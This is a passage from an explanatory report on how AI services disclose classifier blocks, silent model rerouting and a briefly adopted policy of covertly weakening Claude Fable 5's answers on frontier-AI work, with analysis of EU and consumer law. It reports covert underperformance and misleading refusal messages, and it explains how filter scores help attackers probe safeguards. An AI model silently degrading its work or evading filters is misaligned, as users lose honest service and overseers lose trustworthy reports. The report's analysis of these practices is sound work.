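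Anthropic's wording may have contributed to the confusion. In its August post, Anthropic describes the classifiers as smaller automated systems that detect certain requests, but then writes that when a classifier fires, "the model re-routes the user’s request". Its help page title also describes Claude as switching models. Headline writers also have little space, and "refuses" is shorter than an accurate description of a fallback.

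News reports do not show how most users understood the notice. Several of the angry posts NDTV Profit collected were addressed to Anthropic, and one user asked the company whether this was how it supported science. That user had identified who was responsible, whatever they believed about the component. For a biology question that went to the older model, a more accurate notice would have been: "Anthropic's biology filter flagged something in this conversation, so Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Claude Fable 5. The filter is deliberately broad and often flags harmless questions."

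## Deciding how much to disclose: blocks, rerouting and hidden limits

The suggested message to the engineer says that an automated filter blocked her log as possible cyberattack content. It leaves out the score of 0.83, the threshold of 0.80 and the lines that raised the score. The software company could tell her more or less than this. Detail that helps her get her log explained could also help someone else get a harmful request past the filter, and the company usually can't tell which of them is reading.

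### Six levels of disclosure

Each level in the table adds to the one above it.

| Level | What the engineer gets | What she gains | What the safeguard may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A weakened answer, or another model's answer, with no notice | Nothing | Nothing, until users find out |
| That a limit applied | "A restriction on this service affected your request." | She can stop relying on the answer, or go elsewhere | An attacker learns that an attempt failed |
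| Kind of component | "An automated filter stopped your message." | She knows not to argue with the assistant | An attacker learns which layer to work on |
| Policy category | "It flagged possible cyberattack content." | She can spot a mistake and apply for the right kind of access | An attacker learns which of several filters acted |
| Trigger | "Line 14 caused the flag." | She can delete the line and try again | An attacker learns what to disguise |
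| Score and threshold | "The score was 0.83 and the limit is 0.80." | She learns that her log was a near miss | An attacker learns whether each change helps |

The most important step is from disclosing nothing (the first level) to disclosing that a limit applied (the second). A blocked user can see that she got no answer, so a company can disclose nothing only by giving her something that looks like one. If it tells her that a limit applied, an attacker in her position would learn this too.

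An honest user learns more than an attacker from being told which component stopped a request and under which category. Someone who asks for malware can guess that a cybersecurity filter stopped the request, but the engineer is less likely to guess it because she asked for nothing harmful. A company may still want to keep a category confidential if the name alone would reveal an investigation, such as a filter aimed at a particular fraud scheme.

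Naming the exact trigger would save the engineer the most time, but it carries a larger risk. A provider can reduce that risk by publishing common triggers without saying which one applied to a given request. For refusals over a model's internal reasoning, Anthropic lists causes such as a scratchpad section that the model must fill in before it answers. Developers can use the list to find the problem in their own instructions. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) gives a similar list for OpenAI's coding tool Codex, whose users had reported dozens of false positives.

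A score helps an attacker more than any other detail, because it shows whether the latest change brought the request closer to passing. The engineer would gain little from it, since a score of 0.83 does not mean an 83% probability that her log is harmful. OpenAI withholds such figures, telling developers only that it may limit access to its cybersecurity models if "certain thresholds" are met. Most public products can sensibly disclose the category and nothing more detailed. The decision record can still include the score for auditors and the staff who handle complaints.

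### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it made its safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation visible to users. For requests about developing frontier AI models, it chose to weaken the answers without telling users.

Anthropic published the policy on page 13 of a 319-page system card, the document in which it reports a model's tests and safeguards. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the passage on his blog before Anthropic replaced it. According to his post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Anthropic planned to limit Claude's effectiveness on work such as pretraining pipelines (the systems for a model's first and largest stage of training), training across many machines, and AI chip design. Fable 5 would not hand these requests to another model.

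Anthropic named three possible methods: altering the prompt, adding steering vectors (patterns of numbers that push a model's internal activations in a chosen direction), or fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) confirms that the first safeguards modified Claude's capabilities while it ran. It also reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which came with apparent distress. Anthropic says the launched version did not increase this distress.

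In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large. If they sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, more than 30% of their requests would have got a weakened answer. They may have sent more than average, which would make the share smaller. Anthropic also wrote that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests", which is hard to reconcile with a safeguard meant to make its help less effective.

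Critics objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

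Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared that the policy would hold back AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Notifying users of the restriction would address Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's about power. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but had made a serious mistake in hiding it.

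Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, one day after the launch. Flagged requests about frontier development would now fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's promise: "You will see this every time it happens." Anthropic revised the system card the next day and recorded the change in its changelog.

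The company also explained why it had hidden the limits. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the statement from its developer account: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Making them robust takes time. Anthropic could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, which let it launch quickly with very few false positives. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. A spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

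Anthropic says it restricted this work partly to enforce its commercial terms. In the system card, it adds that it doesn't want to speed up developers who may lack comparable safeguards, though it is uncertain how serious that risk is. A spokesperson also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that foreign adversaries might use Claude to optimise their chips.

Some reports misdescribed the hidden limits. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes quiet rerouting to a lesser one. Under the original policy, Fable 5 itself gave the weakened answer. The difference matters because a developer can detect a change of model from the name in the API response, while a modified prompt need not leave a trace there or elsewhere. Anthropic did reroute cybersecurity and biology requests, but with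 a notice from the start.

### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI had already faced complaints about switching models without clear notice. In August 2025, after a troubled launch of GPT-5, the company promised to make it "more transparent about which model is answering a given query" (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected.

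Later that month, subscribers who had chosen the older GPT-4o complained that other models were answering them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI had begun testing a safety router that switched models for individual messages on sensitive and emotional topics. He said that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked" (Willison, 2025). The Decoder noted that Turley's description covered more than acute distress. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that users could not switch the router off, and quotes one complaining of "silent overrides".

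Telling users about a model switch only when they ask has two weaknesses. They have to suspect the switch first, and a true answer may still mislead them. Suppose GPT-5 answers a message about grief, and the user then types "Which model are you?" If the router treats that question as an ordinary message, GPT-4o will answer it and correctly name itself. The user will conclude that GPT-4o also wrote the reply about grief. To prevent this, ChatGPT would need a record of which model wrote each message.

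By October, OpenAI had a help article explaining why "Used GPT-5" might appear in ChatGPT. A user quoted it in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Another user replied that the mobile app did not make the switch clear, and accused OpenAI of rerouting ordinary messages to save resources. The thread doesn't prove the accusation, but it shows that users may come up with their own explanations when they aren't given a clear reason for a switch.

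OpenAI said it wanted to give more careful responses to sensitive messages. If so, the rerouting was not hidden degradation, because nobody meant to make the answers worse. But a user who had deliberately chosen GPT-4o still had reason to want to know that another model had replied.

In the second case, OpenAI began rerouting some users from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2 before most clients displayed a notice. This had happened within about a week of 5 February, the date of OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). In another forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user pasted an explanation in which OpenAI wrote, "We plan to add notifications".

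A subscriber described the result in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the discussion site Hacker News. On the afternoon of 12 February, Codex became much slower and felt different to use. The subscriber switched on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 had written the response. Most users would not investigate this far, and the logged model name does not explain why that model answered.

OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity, and could report mistakes through a feedback command. But someone who hadn't noticed the switch had no reason to do either.

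By April, according to Vaughan, Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request. Repeated flags could also lead OpenAI to reroute everything from an account, so a question about the colour of a button could go to the weaker model. "We flagged this message" would then be false, and an accurate notice would have to mention the account restriction. OpenAI had said in earlier guidance that it planned to replace account-level checks with request-level checks in most cases.

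### Fallback markers and sticky routing

Anthropic's promise that users would see every fallback holds only in products where Anthropic controls the interface. In an operator's product, Anthropic reports the fallback to the operator's software, and users learn of it only if the operator tells them.

Anthropic marks a fallback in three parts of the API response. The "model" field names the model that produced the returned message. A "fallback" block marks where one model's output ends and another's begins, and it names both models and the category of the flag, if there is one. A usage list records every attempt, including those that ended in a refusal.

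For about an hour after a fallback, the API can send new turns straight to the fallback model. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It avoids running a model that would probably decline again. The response then has no fallback block, because no model declined the new turn.

Suppose the support assistant runs on Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as its fallback.

| The engineer's message | What the API does | Fallback block | Model field |
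|---|---|---|---|
| She pastes the log | Fable 5 declines and Opus 4.8 answers | Yes, with the category "cyber" | Opus 4.8 |
| Ten minutes later, she asks how to export the explanation | Opus 4.8 answers directly | No | Opus 4.8 |
| Two hours later, she asks another question | The API tries Fable 5 again | Only if Fable 5 declines | The model that answers |

If the product shows a notice only when it finds a fallback block, the engineer will assume that Fable 5 wrote the second answer. The operator can fix this by reading the model field in every response and showing the model's name beside each answer. The operator can't rely on a one-hour timer, because Anthropic warns that the API may try the original model again at any time.

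The notice on the second answer also needs its own wording. No classifier flagged the question about exporting, so "this message was flagged" would be wrong. The product could say, "Claude Opus 4.8 is still answering because a filter flagged an earlier message." The later response does not repeat the category, so the operator can include it only if they saved it from the first response.

A switch in the middle of an answer can cause a different labelling error. When the API sends an answer piece by piece, the opening data lists the model the operator requested. If a classifier then stops that model, the fallback model continues the text. A label based on the opening data would attribute the whole answer to the first model, so the product should name both models.

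If Opus 4.8 is too overloaded to serve as the fallback, the API returns Fable 5's refusal and suggests a model for the retry. Whether the engineer gets an explanation of the log can therefore depend on how busy Opus 4.8 is. Under the removal test, the flag and the overload jointly caused the refusal, because removing either would have produced an answer. An accurate message would be: "Our filter flagged this message, and the model that normally takes over is busy. You can try again in a few minutes."

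### Weighing the case for secrecy

Anthropic has a serious argument for hiding a safeguard. People who know that a filter has caught them can change their wording until it misses them. The provider then has to widen the filter to cover those variations, which catches more harmless requests. If attackers don't know they have been caught, they have less reason to adapt. On this argument, secrecy also protects honest users, because the provider can keep the filter narrow and fewer of them trigger it.

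However, each person a hidden filter catches by mistake loses more. Chebale, in *Fable 5's silent sabotage*, describes the hidden result as "a subtly worse answer, delivered with full confidence". A researcher might run the suggested code, look for the fault in her own data and spend days on a problem that the provider created. If a hidden filter wrongly affected 10 people who each wasted five hours, and a visible one wrongly affected 100 people who each lost ten minutes, the hidden filter would waste 50 hours in total and the visible one about 17. These numbers are invented, but they show why a comparison of the two filters should include the time people lose as well as the number of false positives.

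The count is also hard to trust when the safeguard is hidden, because users can't report a mistake they don't know about, and the provider loses one of its main ways to find false positives. Anthropic's claim of "very few" may have been right, but no affected user could have checked it.

Hidden limits can also spoil research. Understanding AI reported that critics feared academics would be unable to benchmark Fable 5 properly. A low score on a test of AI engineering could have reflected either the model's ability or the limit placed on it, and readers could not have told which.

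A visible fallback lets researchers separate a model's ability from the effect of its safeguards. Anthropic's system card reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line coding tasks, and that 20.9% of its trials fell back to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model without those safeguards, scored 88%, so the safeguards probably explain much of the gap. If Anthropic had weakened the answers silently, outside testers would have seen only the lower score.

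The most widespread harm is distrust. Understanding AI quotes Lambert as calling a model "categorically misaligned" if it becomes less intelligent without telling him. A user who gets a poor answer wants to know whether the hidden limit caused it, and Anthropic could not have settled that by replying that 99.97% of traffic was unaffected. Suppose that 5% of ordinary answers are poor and that the limit makes every answer it touches poor. Across all traffic, the limit would explain about 0.6% of poor answers, so most suspicion would be mistaken. In an organisation where it affected 30% of requests, it would explain about 90% of them. Users could not tell which case applied to them, so they would have reason to check every poor answer.

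Secrecy is also least effective against the people it is meant to stop. A company building a rival model is more likely than a student to discover a hidden limit, because it has the staff and motive, which a student lacks, to compare Claude's answers with those of other models. Secrecy might still delay the company, because it could know that a limit exists without knowing which answers the limit has weakened.

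Anthropic measures few false positives in the billed categories, including this one, which is some reason to think that a visible filter for this category was workable. It does not establish a low error rate, because the category covers so little traffic that it would produce few false positives even if most of its flags were wrong.

Providers have other ways to protect a visible safeguard. Anthropic charges for some refusals, though honest users also pay when the filter is wrong. OpenAI can restrict an account after repeated flags. These measures have drawbacks, but they don't require the provider to present a weakened answer as the product's best. Secrecy is therefore much easier to justify for triggers, scores and thresholds than for the fact that a limit applied.

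### What a company may leave out

A company may withhold any detail of a refusal as long as it tells the user that a limit affected her request, and nothing else it tells her would prove false or misleading if she later learned what it left out.

The operator can check the second condition by adding the missing fact to the message and seeing whether any of the original wording has to be removed. "A restriction on this service stopped your message" is still true if the operator adds that a cybersecurity filter scored the message at 0.83. The same addition shows that "A technical problem stopped your message" is false. An answer that the operator weakens without notice also fails, because the user would have treated it differently if she had known.

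The operator can therefore replace a specific term with a broader one, but not with one that gives a different reason. If its usage rules prohibit fraud, it can attribute a block by a confidential fraud filter to "our usage rules", but not to "high demand". This leaves room to keep filters confidential and to protect trade secrets, which European courts weigh against a person's right to an explanation.

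If the company names the category in every refusal except those from its fraud filter, users will soon learn that a missing category means the fraud filter refused the request. To prevent this, the company would have to leave the category out of some ordinary refusals as well, following a rule it chose in advance.

A missing notice can mislead in the same way. Once a product tells users that it marks every switch of model, they will assume that an unmarked answer came from the model they selected. An operator that can't detect every switch should not promise to mark them all.

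## What content-moderation rules and practice require

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on companies that carry or store other people's content, requires certain services to send users a statement of reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) calls these statements the most developed existing record of individual decisions with prescribed content. The duty may not apply when an AI system refuses a prompt, but it is a useful model of what an explanation should contain. Data-protection law gives people separate rights to an explanation of some automated decisions.

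### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide, at the users' request. In the text of the Act that the Council of the European Union published in 2022, a provider owes a statement of reasons when it imposes any of these restrictions:

- removing, disabling access to, demoting or otherwise reducing the visibility of specific items that the user provided
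- suspending, ending or limiting payments
- suspending or ending the service, in whole or in part
- suspending or ending the user's account

A provider owes a statement under this article only if it acted because it considered the user's information illegal or contrary to its terms, so a company that closes an account over an unpaid bill does not owe one. The duty begins no later than the day the restriction takes effect and applies whether a person or a program made the decision. It does not apply if the provider lacks the user's electronic contact details, if an authority ordered the action, or if the content is deceptive high-volume commercial material such as spam.

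The Act requires platforms to tell authors when their posts are demoted, which is relevant to hidden degradation. A demoted post is still online, so its author may not notice that fewer people see it, just as a Fable 5 user could not see that an answer had been weakened. The Act makes an exception for spam, perhaps because spammers could use the notices to learn when to change tactics. Anthropic gave a similar reason for hiding its limits, but the Act makes no such exception for ordinary content.

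The statement must describe the restriction and, where relevant, how long and where it applies. It must also give the facts the provider relied on, including whether the provider acted in response to a notice or on its own initiative.

The item on automation covers whether automated means found the content and whether they made the decision. Either can be true without the other, since a moderator may remove a post that a classifier found, and a program may remove a post that another user reported.

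The provider must cite the law or contractual ground it relies on and explain why it considers the content illegal or incompatible with its terms. A category such as "cyber" at most indicates the ground, without explaining why the content violates it.

Finally, the statement must tell the user how to contest the decision. All of this information must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and reasonably allow the user to pursue the available remedies. Under this standard, a company could probably withhold a score of 0.83, because the engineer can dispute the flag without knowing the score. The message "A restriction on this service affected your request" would fail, because it does not tell her what to dispute.

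### Terms, complaints and the public database

Other articles of the Act add duties for particular kinds of service. An online platform is a hosting service that, at its users' request, also makes their information available to the public.

| Duty | Services covered | Are small companies exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14: describe moderation in the terms | All intermediary services, including hosts and search engines | No |
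| Article 15: publish a yearly report on moderation | All intermediary services | Yes, unless the service is "very large" |
| Article 17: give a statement of reasons | Hosting services | No |
| Article 20: handle complaints | Online platforms | Yes, unless the service is "very large" |
| Article 24(5): send statements to the public database | Online platforms | Yes, unless the service is "very large" |

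Article 14 requires a provider's terms to describe the restrictions it imposes on users' information and the tools it uses for moderation, including algorithmic decisions and human review. This description must be in plain language and easy to find. Where this duty applies, a company can't keep the existence of a filter secret, though the article does not expressly require it to disclose thresholds. Disclosing a restriction only in a long system card, as Anthropic first did with its limits on AI research, would meet such a duty poorly.

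The yearly report must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. An operator that has never measured its false positives would have no such figures to report.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform can't make those decisions by automated means alone. A platform would therefore not satisfy the article by having its core model reply, "I've looked at this again and the decision stands." The platform should also keep its decision records for at least those six months.

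A user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to a certified body outside the courts, free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision does not bind either side. The user can also go to court.

Under Article 24(5), platforms must send their decisions and statements of reasons, with personal data removed, to a public database run by the European Commission. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls this revolutionary compared with transparency reports or audits, because the database receives each decision individually.

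### Whether a refused prompt counts

A chatbot company can remove a shared chat, suspend an account or refuse a prompt. Article 17 fits these three actions to different degrees.

The clearest case is a shared chat, where a ChatGPT user creates a link that lets other people read a conversation. OpenAI stores the conversation at the user's request, and disabling the link makes a specific item less visible. If OpenAI disables the link because the content breaks its terms, this is close to a social network removing a post.

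Article 17 explicitly lists account suspension, so the main uncertainty is whether the service counts as hosting. This makes the ambiguity of OpenAI's error code cyber_policy a bigger problem because, if the service does count, an organisation could be owed a statement of reasons when the code means suspended access but not when it means a flagged request.

Article 17 might cover a refused prompt because chat products usually store what users type. Some legal scholars argue that ChatGPT's chat interface and stored prompts meet the definition of hosting. If so, refusing to answer could be a suspension of the service "in part". According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI counts warnings to users as suspensions of the service, which gives this reading some support. Blocking a prompt restricts the user more than a warning does, since she gets no answer.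 But OpenAI chose that label to fit a reporting template, and its choice does not settle what Article 17 means.

There are good arguments on the other side. The classifier withholds an answer, which is not information the engineer provided, and leaves her log in the chat history. "Suspension" also suggests losing a service for some time, whereas she can send another message immediately. The Act's introductory recitals describe the duty in terms of removing information, disabling access to it, or limiting its visibility or monetisation. A classifier's flag for possible cyberattack content is also not necessarily a finding that the log breaks the company's terms.

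On the text alone, the stronger argument seems to be that Article 17 does not cover a single refused prompt, but that argument weakens as refusals accumulate. If repeated flags lead the company to block everything the engineer sends for a week, she has lost part of the service for a definite period, and Article 17 applies much more clearly.

Article 14 may apply to a prompt filter even if Article 17 does not. Article 14 covers restrictions on the use of an intermediary service relating to information that users provide, which includes prompts. A user might therefore be entitled to a general description of the filter but not to the reason it blocked her message.

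OpenAI's published practice also separates these actions. *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that the company may warn a user, block the model from responding to a prompt, prevent a chat from being shared, or ban an account. The company's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers most of 2024, lists terminated accounts, disabled links and restricted GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT), but not blocked prompts. The list is not exhaustive, so the omission does not prove that OpenAI considers blocked prompts to be outside the Act.

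The routes for contesting these measures differ too. OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing* mentions an email notification with an appeal link. Staff review appeals of account terminations, according to the 2024 report. The help page that mentions blocked prompts describes an appeal for people who build GPTs, but none for people whose prompts the system blocked. This seems to be part of a wider pattern. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025) found that the policies of generative AI tools covered the main moderation practices but lacked detail on how to appeal.

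The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* is also worded more weakly than the Act. When OpenAI takes enforcement action, it "may notify you with details and reasons", while Article 17 requires such a notice where it applies. OpenAI wrote the page for users in many countries, which could explain "may", but EU users can't tell from the page when they are entitled to reasons.

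### Where ChatGPT and Claude stand

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. This status applies to search services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports about 185.6 million for ChatGPT search in the six months to 30 September 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet additional duties, such as assessing the risks its service poses to fundamental rights, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

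ChatGPT's designation as a search engine under the DSA does not by itself entitle a user to reasons for a refused prompt, because the duty to give reasons in Article 17 applies to hosting services, not to search engines as such. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* quotes the Commission calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer prompts with or without searching the web. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI did not contest that description.

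The status of the chat function is less clear. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that it is not yet known whether the Commission will ever designate it separately. They argue that it could be a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment for search. That assessment might examine how the filters behave in general, but it would not give the engineer the reason her request was refused.

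A single product can fall under several parts of the Act. OpenAI's 2025 report covers ChatGPT, its search function, GPTs and a developer forum. It states that users can challenge certain decisions under Article 20, which applies to online platforms. Forum posts and private chats are both on OpenAI's services, but only the posts are plainly available to the public.

Anthropic reported well below 45 million monthly EU users for the six months to 31 October 2025. Claude's use may have grown since then, but that threshold only determines whether the additional duties apply. Article 17 has no minimum number of users, so it would apply to a small company's support assistant if the assistant were a hosting service and the refusal were one of the listed restrictions. The complaint and database duties would probably not apply to that assistant, because it does not publish its users' messages.

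### A statement of reasons for the engineer

Suppose Article 17 did apply to the software company. The statement below is based on the decision record for the engineer's request, but the terms and complaint arrangements are invented. The last column shows how much of the statement was already in the original message, "I can't help with harmful activities".

| Required information | Entry in the statement | What the original message supplies |
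|---|---|---|
| Restriction, scope and duration | "We did not process one message, which you sent on 5 October 2026 at 14:02 UTC. You can keep using your account." | That there was a refusal, but not its scope |
| Facts relied on | "The message contained text that our filter scored above its limit for cyberattack content. We acted on our own initiative." | A false fact, since she proposed no harmful activity |
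| Automated means | "An automated filter detected the text and stopped the message. No member of staff reviewed it." | Nothing, and "I" suggests that the assistant decided |
| Legal ground | "We do not claim that the message is illegal." | Nothing, since "harmful" could mean legal or illegal |
| Contractual ground | "Section 4 of our terms lets us stop messages that our filter flags as possible cyberattack content." | No rule |
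| Redress | "You can complain for six months, using the reference req-4471. A member of staff will review the flag. You can also go to court." | Nothing |

A longer first-person explanation would not solve the problem. "I read your log, found attack commands in it and decided not to help" falsely attributes the detection and the decision to an assistant that never received the log, even though it seems to address several of these items. The assistant also could not tell from its own context who or what detected the text, or whether a person had reviewed it.

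Even with the record, the contractual ground is hard to state accurately, because the record contains a classifier's label and not a contract clause. The company could cite a ban on using its product for cyberattacks, but asking what a suspicious log means does not break that rule. The invented Section 4 avoids this false accusation, since the filter did flag the message. However, a clause that lets the company stop whatever its filter flags would justify every false positive. Article 17 also requires the company to explain why the content is incompatible with the ground, and "because our filter flagged it" is a nearly circular explanation.

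If the engineer complains, staff should ask whether the log was the kind of content the filter is meant to stop. If they ask only whether the score was above 0.80, the company will reject every complaint about a false positive.

The timing of a reason also matters. Brandes cites a 2020 US Supreme Court ruling that a public agency may later elaborate on the reason it gave for a decision but may not supply a new one. The ruling does not bind a software company, but it could usefully adopt the same practice. For example, a support worker could tell the engineer more about what the cyberattack category covers. If the core model later produces the explanation that logs might contain personal data, the company should not present this as the reason for the original refusal.

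### Telling users about automation

Civil-society groups and academics first published the Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary standard for content moderation, in 2018, before the EU adopted the Act. Under the Principles, companies should notify users when they remove their content or suspend their accounts. The notice should identify the content, cite the specific rule, state how the company detected the content, including whether detection was automated, and explain how to appeal.

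In January 2021, the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta created to review moderation on Facebook and Instagram, also recommended that the company tell users when automation acts against their content and let them appeal to a person. The recommendation came from a case in which an automated system had removed a breast cancer awareness post by an Instagram user in Brazil because its photographs showed nipples. The company's rules allowed nudity for that purpose, but the system had missed the Portuguese words for "breast cancer" in the image. The company must carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it can decline the Board's recommendations.

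The engineer's refusal has much the same cause. The classifier flagged text that often accompanies attacks and did not account for the purpose that made her question legitimate. If she knows a program made the decision, she can reasonably suspect this kind of mistake and explain the context in her complaint.

Requiring platforms to fill in a field about automation does not guarantee a correct answer. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed all 353.12 million statements of reasons that eight social media platforms submitted during the EU database's first 100 days. It found that a significant fraction of the data was inconsistent, either internally or with the platforms' own transparency reports. The platforms submitted about 3.5 million statements a day, so a single wrong template could misinform a very large number of people.

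Some of the inconsistencies concern automation. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) cites a platform that reported no automated actions in the database, although its transparency reports indicated some automation. It also describes how Snapchat recorded notices from "trusted flaggers", an official role under the Act, before the EU had established the role. Snapchat seems to have confused it with an internal programme of the same name. An operator can make the same kind of mistake by choosing the form option that sounds closest to its system. Operators can avoid contradictory reports by generating the user's notice, the database entry and the yearly statistics from one decision record.

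Completeness has been a problem too. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) reviews an earlier study that found social media platforms formally complied with the Act but left out many informative optional details.

Brandes sets out ten questions that a decision record should answer and finds that the database format can capture full answers to four, partial answers to two and no answers to the other four. The unanswered questions include whether somebody else could work through the decision again and how the user could challenge it. Platforms may still tell users about appeals in the notices they send, since the public database contains only part of the information in those notices.

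Brandes also examined 25 real statements, one from each of 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. The sample is tiny, and a language model coded the statements before Brandes checked its work. Still, it suggests that platforms often name a rule without connecting it to the content, as the software company would if it wrote only "possible cyberattack content".

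Automatic format checks would not catch a false record. Brandes made 164 altered versions of three synthetic records, each with one defect, and ran them through a program that checks a record's structure. The program rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. Such a program can confirm that the engineer's record names a component, but not that this component stopped her message.

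### Whether explanations change what users do

The best-known evidence on the effect of explanations comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators can remove posts with or without giving a reason. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019). Explanations for removals were associated with lower odds that moderators would remove the same users' later posts. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

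The second finding suggests that an automated explanation can be useful without being presented as a message from a person. This is encouraging for operators, who can't have staff write a message for every refusal. But the study was observational, and moderators may have explained removals more often to people who were already likely to follow the rules. It also measured later behaviour, not whether the explanations were true.

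This result may not apply directly to refusals. A Reddit user who learns a community's rule can follow it next time, but the engineer had broken no rule. If the company tells her about the filter, she may send a shorter extract and get an answer. A lower refusal rate would then show only that she had learned to work around a mistake. An operator that counts repeat refusals should therefore measure false positives separately, or it may credit its explanations with an improvement while the filter keeps blocking harmless logs.

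## What consumer-protection and credit law require

Article 17 probably does not cover a single refused prompt, but other laws limit what a company may tell the person it refuses. The most general is the ban on misleading consumers. Lending law is much stricter, and it is a useful model for composite systems because lenders have long combined scores, fixed rules and human judgement in one decision.

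### When "I can't do that" misleads

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all ban misleading commercial practices. In each, a false impression breaks the law only if it is likely to affect a consumer's decision.

| Law | False impression | Effect on a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what she does about the product |
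| Articles 6 and 7 of the EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Information is false, or its presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even if the facts are correct. Leaving out material information also counts | She is likely to make a "transactional decision" that she would not otherwise have made |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Much the same as in the EU | Much the same as in the EU |

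The US test comes from a 1983 FTC policy statement, as Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* explains. In the EU, transactional decisions include buying a product, keeping it, and using a contractual right.

Suppose a company's assistant says "I can't do that" when it is able to carry out a request but a business rule forbids it. Whether this breaks the law depends on what the customer wanted.

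| Request | Business rule | What the customer may do as a result | Is the reply likely to be unlawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancel my subscription" | Send all cancellations to the sales team | Keep paying because she thinks she can't cancel | Yes, if the reply doesn't tell her how to cancel |
| "Is your rival cheaper?" | Never discuss competitors | Buy without comparing prices | Possibly, though she can easily compare them elsewhere |
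| "Write a limerick about your chief executive" | No jokes about staff | Nothing that affects a purchase | No |

The word "can't" makes these cases harder to judge. People often use it to mean "I'm not allowed to", and a customer may understand it that way, so a regulator would have to consider the whole exchange. "I don't have access to cancellations" would be more clearly false if the assistant does have access. The company can avoid the problem by having the assistant say, "We don't handle cancellations in this chat, but you can cancel on your account page."

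A false reason is riskier when it helps to sell something. If a filter blocks a request on every plan but the assistant says "I can't do that on the free plan", the message misleads customers, and some will pay for an upgrade that doesn't help them.

A refusal that gives no reason is usually safer, because a consumer seldom needs the reason to decide what to buy or keep. But if a service secretly gives weaker answers on the subject the consumer subscribed for, the company could be omitting material information.

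These laws give the security engineer less protection. She was using the support assistant for work, and the EU and UK rules protect people acting outside their business or profession. The FTC has also used section 5 to protect small businesses, but individuals can't sue under that section. Her employer would probably have to rely on its contract with the software company or on the law of misrepresentation.

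### What regulators have done

Consumer regulators seem to have published no enforcement actions or guidance on the reasons that AI systems give for refusals. Sayyed (2026), commenting for the think tank TechFreedom, lists the FTC's recent AI cases against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado, all of which concerned claims about what a product could do. A false "I can't", by contrast, understates what the product can do.

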